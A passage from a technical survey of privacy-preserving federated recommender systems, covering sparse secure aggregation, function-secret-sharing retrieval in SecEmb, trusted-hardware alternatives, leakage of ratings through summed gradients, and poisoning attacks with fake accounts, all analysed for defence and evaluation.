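These figures match embeddings of 64 four-byte numbers, sent once to each server. A device could nearly halve them by sending a full set of shares to one server and a short seed to the other, which would use the seed to generate its own random shares. The device would still send 16 MB for 62,423 films in every round of training.

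Almost all of this traffic consists of hidden zeros for films the user has not rated. For a user who has rated 150 of the 62,423 films, the nonzero gradients would fit into 38 KB, but sending only those rows would reveal which films the user had rated.

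## Hiding which items were rated without sending the whole catalogue

If a device downloads only the embeddings it needs for training, its request lists the items the user has rated. Uploading gradients for only those items reveals the same information.

Large shops cannot hide which items a user rated by sending the whole catalogue to every phone. In *Secure Federated Submodel Learning*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave the example of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform with about two billion goods. Even with only 18 numbers per item, its embedding table takes up 134 GB. A user with 100 goods in their history needs only 100 rows, or about 7 KB, but the phone has to tell the server which goods they are to fetch those rows.

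Secure aggregation gives little protection if users send gradients only for the items they have rated. In the Taobao data, with 100 users in a round, there was an 86.7 per cent chance that the total for an item came from a single user, in which case the total is that user's own gradient.

Encrypting the server's memory doesn't hide which items a user downloads either. In *Private Data Leakage via Exploiting Access Patterns of Sparse Features*, Hashemi, Xiong and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn about a user's data just from which rows of an encrypted embedding table the program reads.

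*Federated Select*, a 2022 paper from Google by Charles, Bonawitz and colleagues, compares ways for devices to fetch only part of a model. Sending the whole model and letting the device pick out its part hides the choice but saves no bandwidth. If the server prepares the parts on request, it sees the requests. If it stores them in advance on a content delivery network, the network's operator sees the requests instead. The paper suggests private information retrieval as a remedy but leaves its overhead to later work.

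### Sparse aggregation that reveals positions

Several protocols shorten the upload but reveal or narrow down the positions of the non-zero rows. Niu and colleagues' protocol starts with a private set union, in which the devices learn which goods appear on at least one device's list, but not on whose. Each device then applies two-stage randomised response, as in SDCF, to the goods in the union, and exchanges rows only for the goods on its randomised list. This reduced communication by 80 per cent at the same level of privacy as full uploads with secure aggregation. Weaker privacy settings reduce communication further but give users only deniability. *Private Federated Submodel Learning via Private Set Union* (2023) also uses the union of the users' lists.

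In *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), the servers learn nothing, but every user learns the union of the non-zero positions, which can reveal a lot in a small group. With only two users, each can remove their own items from the union, and the remaining items are ones the other has rated.

*SecEmb* describes similar leaks in three newer protocols:

- In SecAggMask, a device adds some randomly chosen zero rows to its real ones. The server can narrow down the rated items, and it can also read some gradients, because the random masks do not cover all of them.
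- In TopkSecAgg, a device sends the positions of its non-zero gradients along with a few false ones. This protects the values but leaves a short list of candidates.
- Kvsagg hides each user's positions but reveals exactly how many users in the round rated each item.

### Private retrieval from two servers

Private information retrieval lets a device fetch a row from a table without revealing which one. The simplest version uses two servers that hold the same table. The device writes its request as a selector, a list with a 1 for the requested row and a 0 for every other row, and splits the selector into additive shares.

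Suppose a catalogue has four items with the values 2, 5, 4 and 8, and the device wants the third. Its selector is (0, 0, 1, 0). Working modulo 10, the device splits it into (3, 7, 2, 9) and (7, 3, 9, 1), and sends one list to each server. Each server multiplies the item values by the numbers in its list and adds up the results:

- Server 1: 3 × 2 + 7 × 5 + 2 × 4 + 9 × 8 = 121
- Server 2: 7 × 2 + 3 × 5 + 9 × 4 + 1 × 8 = 73

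The device adds the answers and gets 194, which is 4 modulo 10, the value of the third item. The shares of the other items cancel, and each list on its own looks random. For real embeddings, the servers repeat this calculation for each entry.

The answers are short, but each selector has one entry for every item in the catalogue. An embedding table with 64 numbers per item is as long as 64 selectors, so a user who wanted more than 64 items would transfer less data by downloading the whole table.

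### Compressing the selector into a key

Function secret sharing shortens the request. It treats the selector as a point function, which has only one non-zero value: it returns 1 for the wanted item's number and 0 for all others. The device splits this function into two short keys, one for each server, and each server expands its key into a full list of shares. Neither key alone reveals the wanted item, but the two lists add up to the selector.

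The keys can be short because the servers generate most of the random numbers themselves, using a binary tree with one leaf for each item.

1. The device gives each server a different random seed for the top of the tree.
2. At each node, the server uses a pseudorandom generator to turn the seed into two new seeds, one for each branch. It also computes a control bit for each branch.
3. At each level, one branch leads towards the wanted item and the other leads away from it. The device puts a correction for that level in both keys. A server applies the correction only where its control bit is 1. On the path to the wanted item, this is true of exactly one server, and the correction makes the two servers' seeds and control bits equal on the branch that leads away.
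4. Below that branch, both servers compute the same numbers. One server reverses the sign of all its results, so the shares of those items add up to zero.
5. At the wanted item, the seeds still differ. A final correction makes the two shares add up to the value the device has chosen.

For the last step, suppose that at the wanted item the first server's seed yields 6 and the second server's yields 9, again modulo 10. The device sets the final correction to 4 so that the two servers' results add up to 1. The first server has a control bit of 1, so it adds the correction and gets 6 + 4 = 10, which is 0 modulo 10. The second server reverses the sign of 9 and gets −9, which is 1 modulo 10. At another item, both might get 7, and the results cancel because 7 − 7 = 0. Each server sees only random-looking seeds throughout the tree, so it cannot tell where the path runs.

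Doubling the catalogue adds only one level to the tree. In the scheme that *SecEmb* uses, each level adds 130 bits to each key. A catalogue of 1,682 items needs 11 levels and one of 93,386 needs 17, so a 55-fold larger catalogue lengthens each key from about 180 bytes to about 280. An uncompressed selector of four-byte numbers for the larger catalogue would take 374 KB. *GPU-based Private Information Retrieval for On-Device Machine Learning Inference* (Lam, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) used a version with longer keys, which took 1,280 bytes for a table of a million rows and 1,408 bytes for four million.

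### Retrieval and upload in SecEmb

Mai and Pang, who had earlier built PrivMVMF, designed *SecEmb* with three colleagues to use these keys for both downloads and uploads.

1. For each item it needs, the device makes a pair of retrieval keys and sends one to each server.
2. Each server expands the key over the whole catalogue, multiplies the item embeddings by the resulting numbers, and returns the total.
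3. The device adds the two totals to recover the embedding. It trains on the embeddings it has fetched and never stores the full table.
4. To upload an item's gradient, the device makes keys for another point function, whose value at that item is the gradient instead of 1.
5. Each server expands these keys for all users and adds up the results for each item. One server sends its totals to the other, which combines the two sets to get the sum of the gradients and updates the model.

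The simplest way to upload a gradient is to use one pair of keys per entry. With 64 entries per item, this can take more bandwidth than sending the whole catalogue. The designers therefore made the point function's value an item's whole row of entries, so each item needs only one pair of keys and only the final correction becomes longer.

The download and the upload follow the same path through the tree, so the device can reuse the retrieval key and upload only a new final correction. For 64 four-byte numbers, this correction is 256 bytes per server. The table shows the effect on each user's upload per round, in megabytes, for matrix factorisation.

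| Method | 1,682 items | 93,386 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full upload, shared between two servers | 0.86 | 47.81 |
| One pair of keys per gradient entry | 4.56 | 17.43 |
| One pair of keys per row | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| One pair per row, with the retrieval key reused | 0.17 | 0.52 |

In the larger test, each user fetches 500 items. The retrieval keys account for about half of the 0.52 MB and the gradient corrections for the other half. As the previous section noted, a device could nearly halve a full upload by sending one server a short seed. SecEmb could reduce its upload similarly. A user's two keys differ only in their starting seeds and control bits, so the device could send the shared part to one server, which would pass it to the other.

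### Padding and truncation

The number of keys would reveal how many items a user has rated, so every user sends the same number. The servers can set this number to a multiple of the average number of rated items per user, which they obtain through secure aggregation. A user with fewer ratings also fetches random unrated items and uploads zero gradients for them. The keys hide these extra items, so the servers cannot identify them by comparing rounds, which they can do with FedRec's decoys.

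A user with more ratings than the limit trains on a random selection of them. The limits in the tests were 200, 300 or 500 items, depending on the dataset. In the MovieLens dataset with ten million ratings, the limit was 300, and slightly more than a tenth of users exceeded it. Since the average user had rated 143 films, these heavy users must have supplied at least a fifth of all the ratings. A device with 1,000 ratings would use only 300 in each round. It draws a new selection every time, so all its ratings eventually contribute, but each is used less often than a light user's.

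*SecEmb* calls the protocol lossless. The encoding does return the exact sum of the gradients the devices submit, apart from rounding, but training is not lossless for users above the limit. A higher limit would reduce the loss but require more keys from everyone. A system with implicit feedback would need still more keys, because the device would also have to fetch its negative samples. With four negatives for each chosen item, a limit of 500 would cover the full history only of users who had chosen at most 100 items.

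### What the security proof covers

*SecEmb* proves that if one server and any number of users pool everything they see, they learn nothing about an honest user's items or gradients beyond what the summed gradients reveal. The proof uses a simulator, an algorithm that receives only this sum and public settings, such as the number of keys per user, and produces messages that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the real ones. A separate theorem covers the download, where there is no sum and the simulator needs only the public settings.

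This guarantee holds only if the pseudorandom generator is secure and the two servers do not collude. If the servers pooled their keys, they could expand them and read every item and gradient, including those from any earlier rounds whose keys they had kept.

The proofs also don't fully cover the final design. The theorems treat the download and the upload separately, but the protocol uses the same seeds for both. This is safe only if the seeds yield different random numbers for each. In the example above, the final correction for the value 1 was 4. If a gradient entry of 5 used the same random numbers, 6 and 9, its correction would be 8. Either server could subtract 4 from 8 and conclude that the entry was 5 or −3, depending on an unknown sign. The published algorithms require only that the conversion from seeds give random-looking numbers, so a careful implementation would use a separate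 conversion for each stage.

### Bandwidth, computation and accuracy

The saving depends on how much of the model consists of item embeddings. *SecEmb* reports the upload per user per round, in megabytes, from tests on four models.

| Model | 1,682 items, full upload | 1,682 items, SecEmb | 93,386 items, full upload | 93,386 items, SecEmb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.86 | 0.17 | 47.81 | 0.52 |
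| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.44 | 0.13 | 29.89 | 0.44 |
| Factorisation machine | 0.91 | 0.18 | 47.82 | 0.53 |
| DeepFM | 14.95 | 14.22 | 50.45 | 3.16 |

DeepFM combines a factorisation machine with a neural network. On the smaller dataset, it has about 1.76 million parameters outside the item embeddings. Every user's training changes these parameters, so the device has to share all of them in full, and SecEmb reduces the upload by only 5 per cent. On a catalogue of 93,386 items, the embeddings make up most of the model, and SecEmb reduces the upload 16-fold.

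Downloads for matrix factorisation fell from 0.43 to 0.10 MB on the smaller dataset and from 23.91 to 0.26 MB on the larger one. The largest reductions were on an Amazon dataset with 9.3 million items, where uploads for two models that predict a user's next purchase shrank by factors of 2,342 and 2,549.

Making the keys for 93,386 items took the device 0.74 milliseconds, compared with 51 milliseconds for sharing the full matrix. Both times are short, so the saving in memory probably matters more on phones. Training on this dataset used 214 times less memory on average, because the device held only the rows it had fetched.

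The designers also compared SecEmb with four methods that compress the gradients by rounding the numbers or approximating the matrix with fewer numbers. These methods work with secure aggregation but lose some information. For matrix factorisation on the 25-million-rating MovieLens data, they reduced uploads by factors of 4 to 16, with errors (RMSE) of 0.870 to 0.874 stars, while SecEmb reduced uploads by a factor of 62, with an error of 0.864. On the data from the review site Yelp, which has 93,386 items, the errors were practically identical, at 1.049 or 1.050. On the smallest dataset, rounding each number to one of three values reduced uploads by a factor of 8, compared with 5 for SecEmb.

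Across all the tests, the compressed models' errors averaged 1.3 to 2.0 per cent higher than SecEmb's. The comparison does not include a model trained on full histories without compression, so it does not show how much the limit on ratings reduces accuracy.

### The servers' workload

Each server has to process the whole catalogue for every key, because skipping an item would require knowing that the user did not want it. Its work is therefore proportional to the product of the numbers of users, keys and items.

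*SecEmb* reports timings for the MovieLens dataset with one million ratings. The version used has 3,883 films, and each user was limited to 300 keys. A round took about 5 seconds with 100 users and 25 seconds with 500. The Yelp data has 24 times as many items and a limit of 500 keys, so at the same speed a round with 100 users would take more than three minutes.

The same appendix gives a time of 127 minutes for 100 users with a system based on CKKS encryption, about 1,600 times SecEmb's time. This probably overstates SecEmb's advantage. The CKKS time implies over a minute of server work for each user's roughly 250,000 numbers. In the vehicle study described earlier, encrypting slightly more numbers took 0.22 seconds, and adding ciphertexts is usually much faster than encryption.

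Lam and colleagues measured retrieval from a table of a million rows of 256 bytes each, the size of a 64-number embedding. A 32-thread CPU processed 21 requests per second, and a single GPU processed 1,358. If 100 users each sent 500 keys, a server would need about 39 minutes per round with the CPU and 37 seconds with the GPU. Both servers have to do this work in each of many training rounds.

Reusing the retrieval keys saves the servers from expanding the tree again for the upload, but only if they store the results. At 16 bytes per item for each key, storing them for 100 users on the Yelp data would take about 75 GB. The servers could instead recompute the results, which would take less memory but more time.

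As with plain two-server sharing, the servers can simply leave out a user whose phone disconnects after the download.

The second server is harder to provide. The designers suggest a company that sells cryptographic or evaluation services, but Chai and colleagues considered that kind of arrangement hard to find in practice. Lam and colleagues suggest a consortium of companies that act as each other's second server. Adding more servers means that more of them would have to collude, but it also makes the keys much longer. According to *SecEmb*, communication then grows roughly with the square root of the catalogue size (about 306 for 93,386 items) instead of its logarithm (about 17).

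A single server can also answer private requests if the device encrypts them homomorphically. This removes the need for a second organisation but requires far more computation. For a table of a million rows, Lam and colleagues put the communication at 14 KB to 60 MB, compared with about 1.25 KB for their two-server system. *Secure Embedding Aggregation for Federated Representation Learning* (2022) combined private retrieval with secret sharing and Paillier encryption before SecEmb appeared.

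### Groups of items and hashed positions

A simpler approach is to divide the items into groups and request whole groups, which Charles and colleagues suggest for large vocabularies. If a shop divided 93,386 items at random into 1,000 groups, a user who had rated 100 items would need about 95 groups, containing about 8,900 items. The download would be 2.3 MB, about nine times SecEmb's, and the server would still learn that the user had rated none of the other 84,500 items. Grouping items by subject would require fewer groups per user but reveal the user's interests.

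Grouping items is more useful when private retrieval also hides which items the user wants from each group. Lam and colleagues divide the table into bins, and the device sends one key for every bin, whether or not the user wants anything from it. Each key covers only its own bin, so the server goes through the table once for the whole batch instead of once per item. But if two wanted items fall into the same bin, the device can fetch only one of them. To reduce these losses, they also keep the most popular items in a small separate table. Every device sends a fixed number of requests to each table, adding dummy requests where necessary, because the number of requests to each table would otherwise reveal how popular the user's items were.

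For a MovieLens recommender that looks up 72 items per recommendation on average, a GPU system raised throughput from 44 to 2,821 recommendations per second without reducing accuracy. However, the system only reads the embedding table. In federated training, the embeddings change every round, so a device cannot rely on rows it fetched earlier and also needs a private way to upload its gradients.

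Cuckoo hashing can avoid most of the collisions. Two public hash functions assign each item to two possible bins, and the device places each of its items in one of the two so that no bin holds more than one. This occasionally fails, but the server processes each item only about twice per user, instead of 500 times for 500 keys. *PREAMBLE* (2025) combines cuckoo hashing with function secret sharing for vectors whose non-zero entries come in blocks. Item gradients have this form because all the entries for a rated item are in one row.

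### Trusted hardware

*FEDORA* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second server with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the server's operator should not be able to read. It combines this with oblivious memory, which moves and re-encrypts data after each access so that the pattern of reads looks random. The work per request grows with the logarithm of the table size, so the system can handle much larger catalogues than private retrieval can. The paper tests tables with up to 250 million rows.

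FEDORA gives every user 100 real or dummy items to hide how many items are in a user's history. The total number of reads can still leak information if the server combines requests for the same item. For example, a single read would reveal that all the users had asked for the same item. FEDORA therefore randomises the number of reads under a form of differential privacy, so it sometimes makes unnecessary reads and sometimes leaves out an item that a user needs.

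Users have to trust the hardware instead of a second organisation. The prototype also assumes that the chip has a small area of protected memory, which commercial products lack, although Liu and colleagues say the system could work without it, only more slowly. They assume no users collude with the operator, whereas SecEmb tolerates any number of users colluding with one server.

Suh, Xiong and colleagues (2025) propose using deep hash embedding, which computes an item's embedding from its ID instead of looking it up in a table, so an attacker has no row accesses to observe.

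### Newer protocols

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three servers and a secret-shared shuffle, the technique also used in *Garland*. The device sends shares of its non-zero values and a compressed description of their positions. The servers pad the list to its full length with secret-shared zeros, then shuffle it so that each value reaches the right position without any server learning the order. They need one full-length shuffle per user, while SecEmb's servers go through the catalogue once for every key.

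Another approach uses no servers. In *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), users exchange messages directly and send only their largest gradients. A limited number of colluding users cannot learn anyone else's gradients, however much computing power they have. But before training, users must prepare random values for every position in the model, so this preparation still grows with the model's full length.

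Two recommenders avoid sending item rows. *Dynamic Feature-Embedding Communication via Codebook Distillation for Federated Recommendation* (2026) replaces them with shared codes that each combine information from several items. This shortens messages, but if a device sent only the codes for its user's items, the server could still narrow down what those items were. In *CollabBank* (2026), devices upload compact summaries once, and the server uses them to build a bank of memories for clusters of users. A device later sends a short query and receives a combination of the relevant memories in a single exchange. The amount of data sent no longer grows with the catalogue, but a server that can read the query learns something about the user's tastes, even without a list of items.

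## What the summed gradients still reveal

Encryption and secret sharing hide each user's upload, but in most designs the server still sees the sum of the uploads. FedMF hides the sum from the server, but any user can compute it by decrypting the item embeddings in two successive rounds and subtracting one set from the other. The security proofs, such as the theorem in *SecEmb*, do not limit what the sum reveals.

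### More unknowns than equations

Mai and Pang argue that the sums in PrivMVMF leak only trivial information about individual ratings, because the server has far more unknowns than equations. Each entry in a summed row gives the server one equation, so in their MovieLens experiments, 3,952 films with six entries each give about 24,000 equations. There are about 1.8 million unknowns (914,676 ratings and as many sampled unrated items), not counting the users' personal attributes.

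By this count, the server cannot solve for everything after one round, but individual ratings may still be exposed. If only one user contributed to a row, the row is that user's own gradient, and the server can analyse it without solving the rest of the system. The ratings also stay the same from round to round while the embeddings change. In a system without decoys, the equations would outnumber the ratings after 39 rounds, although later equations would nearly repeat earlier ones.

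An attacker may also want much less than the full set of ratings. *DeSIA* (2025) presents attacks that use small, fixed sets of published statistics to try to infer one attribute of a person, or whether that person is in the data.

### Rows with a single contributor

The Amazon Cell Phone data that Yuan and colleagues attacked has 13,174 users, 5,970 items and 103,593 interactions. If 1 per cent of the users take part in a round, these 132 people bring about 1,040 interactions, or c = 0.17 per item. If all items are equally popular, the share of touched items with exactly one contributor is approximately

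c e^(−c) / (1 − e^(−c))

which is 92 per cent. About 950 items receive a gradient, and some 870 of them receive it from one user.

The same calculation for the datasets in *SecEmb*, with 100 users per round, shows how much the share depends on the catalogue.

| Dataset | Items | Average contributors per item | Touched items with one contributor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | 1,682 | 6.3 | 1% |
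| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 3,883 | 4.3 | 6% |
| MovieLens, 10 million ratings | 10,681 | 1.3 | 48% |
| MovieLens, 25 million ratings | 62,423 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Yelp | 93,386 | 0.11 | 95% |

Real items are not equally popular, which lowers these figures. If half of the Amazon interactions fell on the most popular 5 per cent of items, the share would drop from 92 to 76 per cent. Decoys and negative samples also lower it. With four negative samples for each chosen item and equal popularity, it would be about 63 per cent. Still, the 86.7 per cent that Niu and colleagues found for Taobao came from real purchases, in which popularity was uneven. Researchers run most of their tests on small public datasets, which make the problem look much rarer than it would be in a large shop.

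### Grouping rows by user

All of one user's rows are multiples of the same vector, so rows that point along the same line probably come from the same person. The server therefore does not need to know in advance which rows have a single contributor. Suppose the user in the running example, with u = (1, 2), takes part in a round with one other user, whose embedding is (2, −1), and both have rated item 3.

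| Item | First user's row | Second user's row | Sum | Second entry divided by first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2.5, 5) | none | (2.5, 5) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | none | (1, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) | (2, 1.5) | 0.75 |
| 8 | none | (3, −1.5) | (3, −1.5) | −0.5 |
| 9 | none | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) | −0.5 |

The server can see that items 1 and 2 belong to one person and items 8 and 9 to another. It can then split the mixed row, because (2, 1.5) equals 1 × (1, 2) plus 0.5 × (2, −1), and no other combination of the two directions fits. With 132 users and embeddings of 64 numbers, the server would have 8,646 pairs of users to try for each mixed row, and a wrong pair would almost never fit.

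In the Amazon example, an average user has about eight items, and between six and seven of them would have no other contributor in the round. The server would get an anonymous shopping history from the rows for those items. With explicit ratings, it could also search for the whole-star ratings that fit those rows as a group, as it can with a single upload.

The history may not stay anonymous for long, because the server usually knows who took part in each round. If the same history appears in a second round, on average only about 1.3 of the other 131 participants will be there again by chance. After a third appearance, only one candidate will almost always remain. Fresh negative samples would not prevent this, just as fresh decoys do not protect users of FedRec. *Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) warns of the same weakness in single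 uploads, which would apply equally to rows that the server has grouped by user.

No attack of this kind on the sums in a federated recommender seems to have been published, so these figures are calculated, not measured. They assume matrix factorisation, one gradient step per round and exact sums. Several local steps or a neural scoring function would make one user's rows less parallel and the grouping less reliable. But some protocols make the attack easier. FedNCF and Kvsagg reveal to the server how many users contributed to each item. In PrivMVMF the server sees the item IDs in every upload, so when only one user contributed to an item, it knows which user that was.

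The closest precedent, cited by Minto and colleagues, is work by Calandrino and colleagues in which an attacker manipulates an ordinary recommender to reveal personal information about other users.

### Does a larger crowd help?

Research on other kinds of model gives conflicting answers. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured leakage by mutual information, which is the amount that the sum tells the server about one user's data. They proved that, for N users, the leakage in one round is at most a term proportional to 1/(N − 1) plus

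(d/2) log(N / (N − 1))

where d is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. For large N, doubling the number of users roughly halves the limit. In a test on CIFAR10, a collection of small images, the leakage fell below 5 per cent of the information in a batch with 20 users. It grew with the number of training rounds.

The proof assumes that all users' data come from the same distribution and that every user's gradient covers the whole model. Neither assumption holds for item embeddings. For each item's row, the relevant N is the number of people who contributed to that item. If only one person contributed, N is 1 and the formula sets no limit.

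*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) is much less reassuring. In its test, the server has two possible updates from one user and must decide which one the user sent, using a single sum in which the other users' updates act as noise. On census data, with a model of 210 parameters and 60 to 90 users per round, the server could keep both error rates down to 0.5 per cent. Raising the number of users from 60 to 90 barely improved privacy.

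They explain this by the size of the model. The difficulty of the test depends on the distance between the two updates, measured in standard deviations of the noise. In the worst case this distance is at least

2√(d/n)

where d is now the number of parameters and n the number of other users. With 210 parameters and 59 others it is 3.8, which would already let the server be right about 97 per cent of the time. Halving the distance takes four times as many users. A recommender for 1,682 films with 64 numbers each has over 100,000 parameters, so even a very large round would provide little cover.

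Elkordy and colleagues bounded how much the server learns about a typical user's data, while Ngo and colleagues tested whether it can confirm a guess when the two candidates are as different as possible. The second test applies to a server that already suspects a user of having a certain history.

The finished model can leak too. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) points out that secure aggregation does not limit what the published result reveals about a donor. Its test for leakage relies on the fact that models tend to fit the people in their training data slightly better than other people.

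### Comparing rounds

Sums from different rounds can reveal individual values when the participants change. Suppose users A, B and C have the values 25, 0 and −10, and a different pair takes part in each of three rounds. The server learns that A + B = 25, B + C = −10 and A + C = 15. Adding the first and third sums and subtracting the second gives 50, which is twice A's value.

Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, showed that a server can separate individual users' updates from the sums without any manipulation. If it picks a fixed fraction of the N users at random each round, it can almost certainly recover every user's update after about N rounds. This is a worst case, because it assumes that each user's update stays the same between rounds. Recommender updates come closest to this late in training, when the embeddings hardly change.

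So et al. propose grouping users into batches of T who always take part together, so that the server can never isolate anything smaller than a batch's sum. A larger T protects users better but leaves fewer people available for each round, which slows training. The protection is weaker in a recommender, because if only one person in a batch has rated an item, the batch's sum for that item is still that person's gradient.

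An attacker can also learn about one user without recovering the whole update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) extracts a few features of each user's update from the sums. It trains a separate inference model for each round and combines their results. This method identified training records more accurately than trying to separate the complete updates.

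### Servers that send altered models

A server that departs from the protocol can learn even more, by filling a round with fake accounts or by sending different users different models. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes two attacks that use inconsistent models. Both work regardless of how many users take part, and would work even if the cryptography were perfect, because they use only the sum that the protocol is meant to reveal.

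A simple version of this works on matrix factorisation when each device solves for its user embedding exactly, as in the Helsinki algorithm and PrivMVMF. The server sends the real item embeddings to its target and embeddings of zero to everyone else. The other devices then have nothing to fit, so the regularisation term makes each of them choose u = 0. Their gradients are therefore all zero, and the sum equals the target's upload. In PrivMVMF, the server would also have to set the attribute embeddings to zero.

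Very small random numbers would work almost as well as zeros and be harder to notice. As a safeguard, users could compare short hashes of the models they received before uploading anything, which would show whether they had different versions. This would not expose a server that sent everyone the same altered model.

### Adding noise to the sum

Differential privacy can limit all these leaks, including ones nobody has found yet. In the central version, noise is added to the sum, and the guarantee limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of the noisy sum. Under local differential privacy, each user adds the full amount of noise. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources, so with 100 users the sum is ten times as noisy as it would be if the same amount were added once.

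Someone has to add that noise without seeing the exact sum first. With two servers this is easy. In *SecEmb*, each device clips its gradients to a maximum length Δ, and each server adds Gaussian noise to its own share of the total before they combine the shares. The noise has a standard deviation of

σ = √(ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ/ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each server adds noise of 3.4Δ. This gives 4.8Δ in the combined sum, the amount the standard formula for Gaussian noise requires. But a curious server can subtract the noise it added, leaving only 3.4Δ, so each server should add about 40 per cent more.

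The designers measured how the noise affected accuracy with 100 and 500 users per round. For matrix factorisation on the MovieLens dataset of one million ratings, accuracy fell by at most 2 per cent for ε of 2 or more. Larger rounds did better because more users share the same noise, and models with more parameters did worse. Adding noise to the sum instead of to each upload improved performance by over 57 per cent on MovieLens for ε below 1.5, and by over 47 per cent on Yelp for ε below 13.

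These values of ε limit the privacy loss for a single rating. The guarantee for a user's whole history is much weaker, because under basic composition the loss for a user with 100 ratings could be up to 100 times as large.

*Private Alternating Least Squares* (Chien, Jain and colleagues, 2021) protects each user's whole history. Its method alternates between solving for the user embeddings and solving for the item embeddings. It limits each person's influence by clipping the user embeddings and letting each user contribute to at most k items. It then adds noise to two sums per item, one built from the embeddings of the item's users and the other from those embeddings multiplied by the ratings. Each user's own embedding needs no noise, because only that user sees it. The method also converges in few rounds, so less noise builds up.

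On the MovieLens dataset of ten million ratings, Chien and colleagues' method matched the error of the best earlier private method using only 23 per cent of the users. With all users, its error was at least 7 per cent lower. On a dataset twice that size, its recommendations were competitive with those of the same method without noise. The method was designed for a trusted central party, but the server only needs sums, which secure aggregation could supply.

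They name the uneven popularity of items as one of the main difficulties, and the SecEmb formula shows why. With 64 entries per row and noise of 4.8Δ on each, the noise in a row is about 39 times as long as the longest gradient one user can send. The combined gradients of thousands of users who agree about a popular film would easily outweigh that noise, but those of ten users could not. When only one user contributes a gradient for an item, the noise protects that user by keeping the model from learning almost anything about the item from them.

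### Hidden uploads and poisoned gradients

Hiding uploads makes it harder for the server to reject harmful ones. In a poisoning attack, someone registers fake accounts and uploads gradients designed to ruin the model or promote a product. Common defences compare the uploads with each other, for example by taking the median of each entry instead of the mean, or by discarding gradients that look unlike the rest. The server needs to see the individual values to do either.

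Items with few ratings are the easiest to manipulate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) that taking the median of the gradients for an item protects it only while fake gradients are a minority of them. In their data from the games platform Steam, 97 per cent of the games have fewer than 200 interactions. An attacker with 5 per cent of the accounts has 197 accounts, enough to outnumber the real players on most of these games.

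The Spattack attack reduced recommendation quality by 47 to 98 per cent with 3 per cent of the accounts. One version uploads the same random noise from every fake account. It needs no information about anyone else's gradients, so hiding honest users' gradients does not stop it. On Steam, this version cut the share of users whose test game appeared in the top ten from 0.69 to 0.03, compared with about 0.10 for a random ranking.

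The median and the other filters tested also failed against small numbers of fake accounts, even though the server could read every upload. Encryption prevents the server from using these filters, which matters mainly for popular items, where honest users outnumber the fake ones and a filter could help. On rarely rated items, the filters barely worked anyway.

Several proposals try to combine privacy with resistance to poisoning:

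- **Sending only signs.** *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* mentions two earlier schemes that work with secure aggregation, in which users upload only the sign of each entry. No account can then add more than one vote per entry, but fake accounts can still outvote a handful of real users.
- **Limiting the range.** *SecEmb* suggests that the servers could restrict the size of a gradient by restricting the length of the final correction in its key. This does not seem workable. In the earlier example, a gradient of 1 needed a correction of 4 when the seeds yielded 6 and 9. With seeds that yield 6 and 2, it would need 7. The correction has to look random whatever the gradient is, so its size cannot reveal whether the gradient is too large.
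- **Trusted intermediaries.** In *FastPFRec* (2026), trusted nodes between the users and the server look for anomalies and add up the uploads, so the server cannot trace an update to its source. Users then have to trust the nodes instead of the server.
- **Defences on the device.** *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* adds two penalties to honest users' training. They counteract attackers who make an item resemble popular ones or use popular items to imitate users' tastes.

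The last of these fits best with encryption because the server does not have to inspect anything. But its penalties target attacks that promote particular items and would probably do little against random noise like Spattack's.
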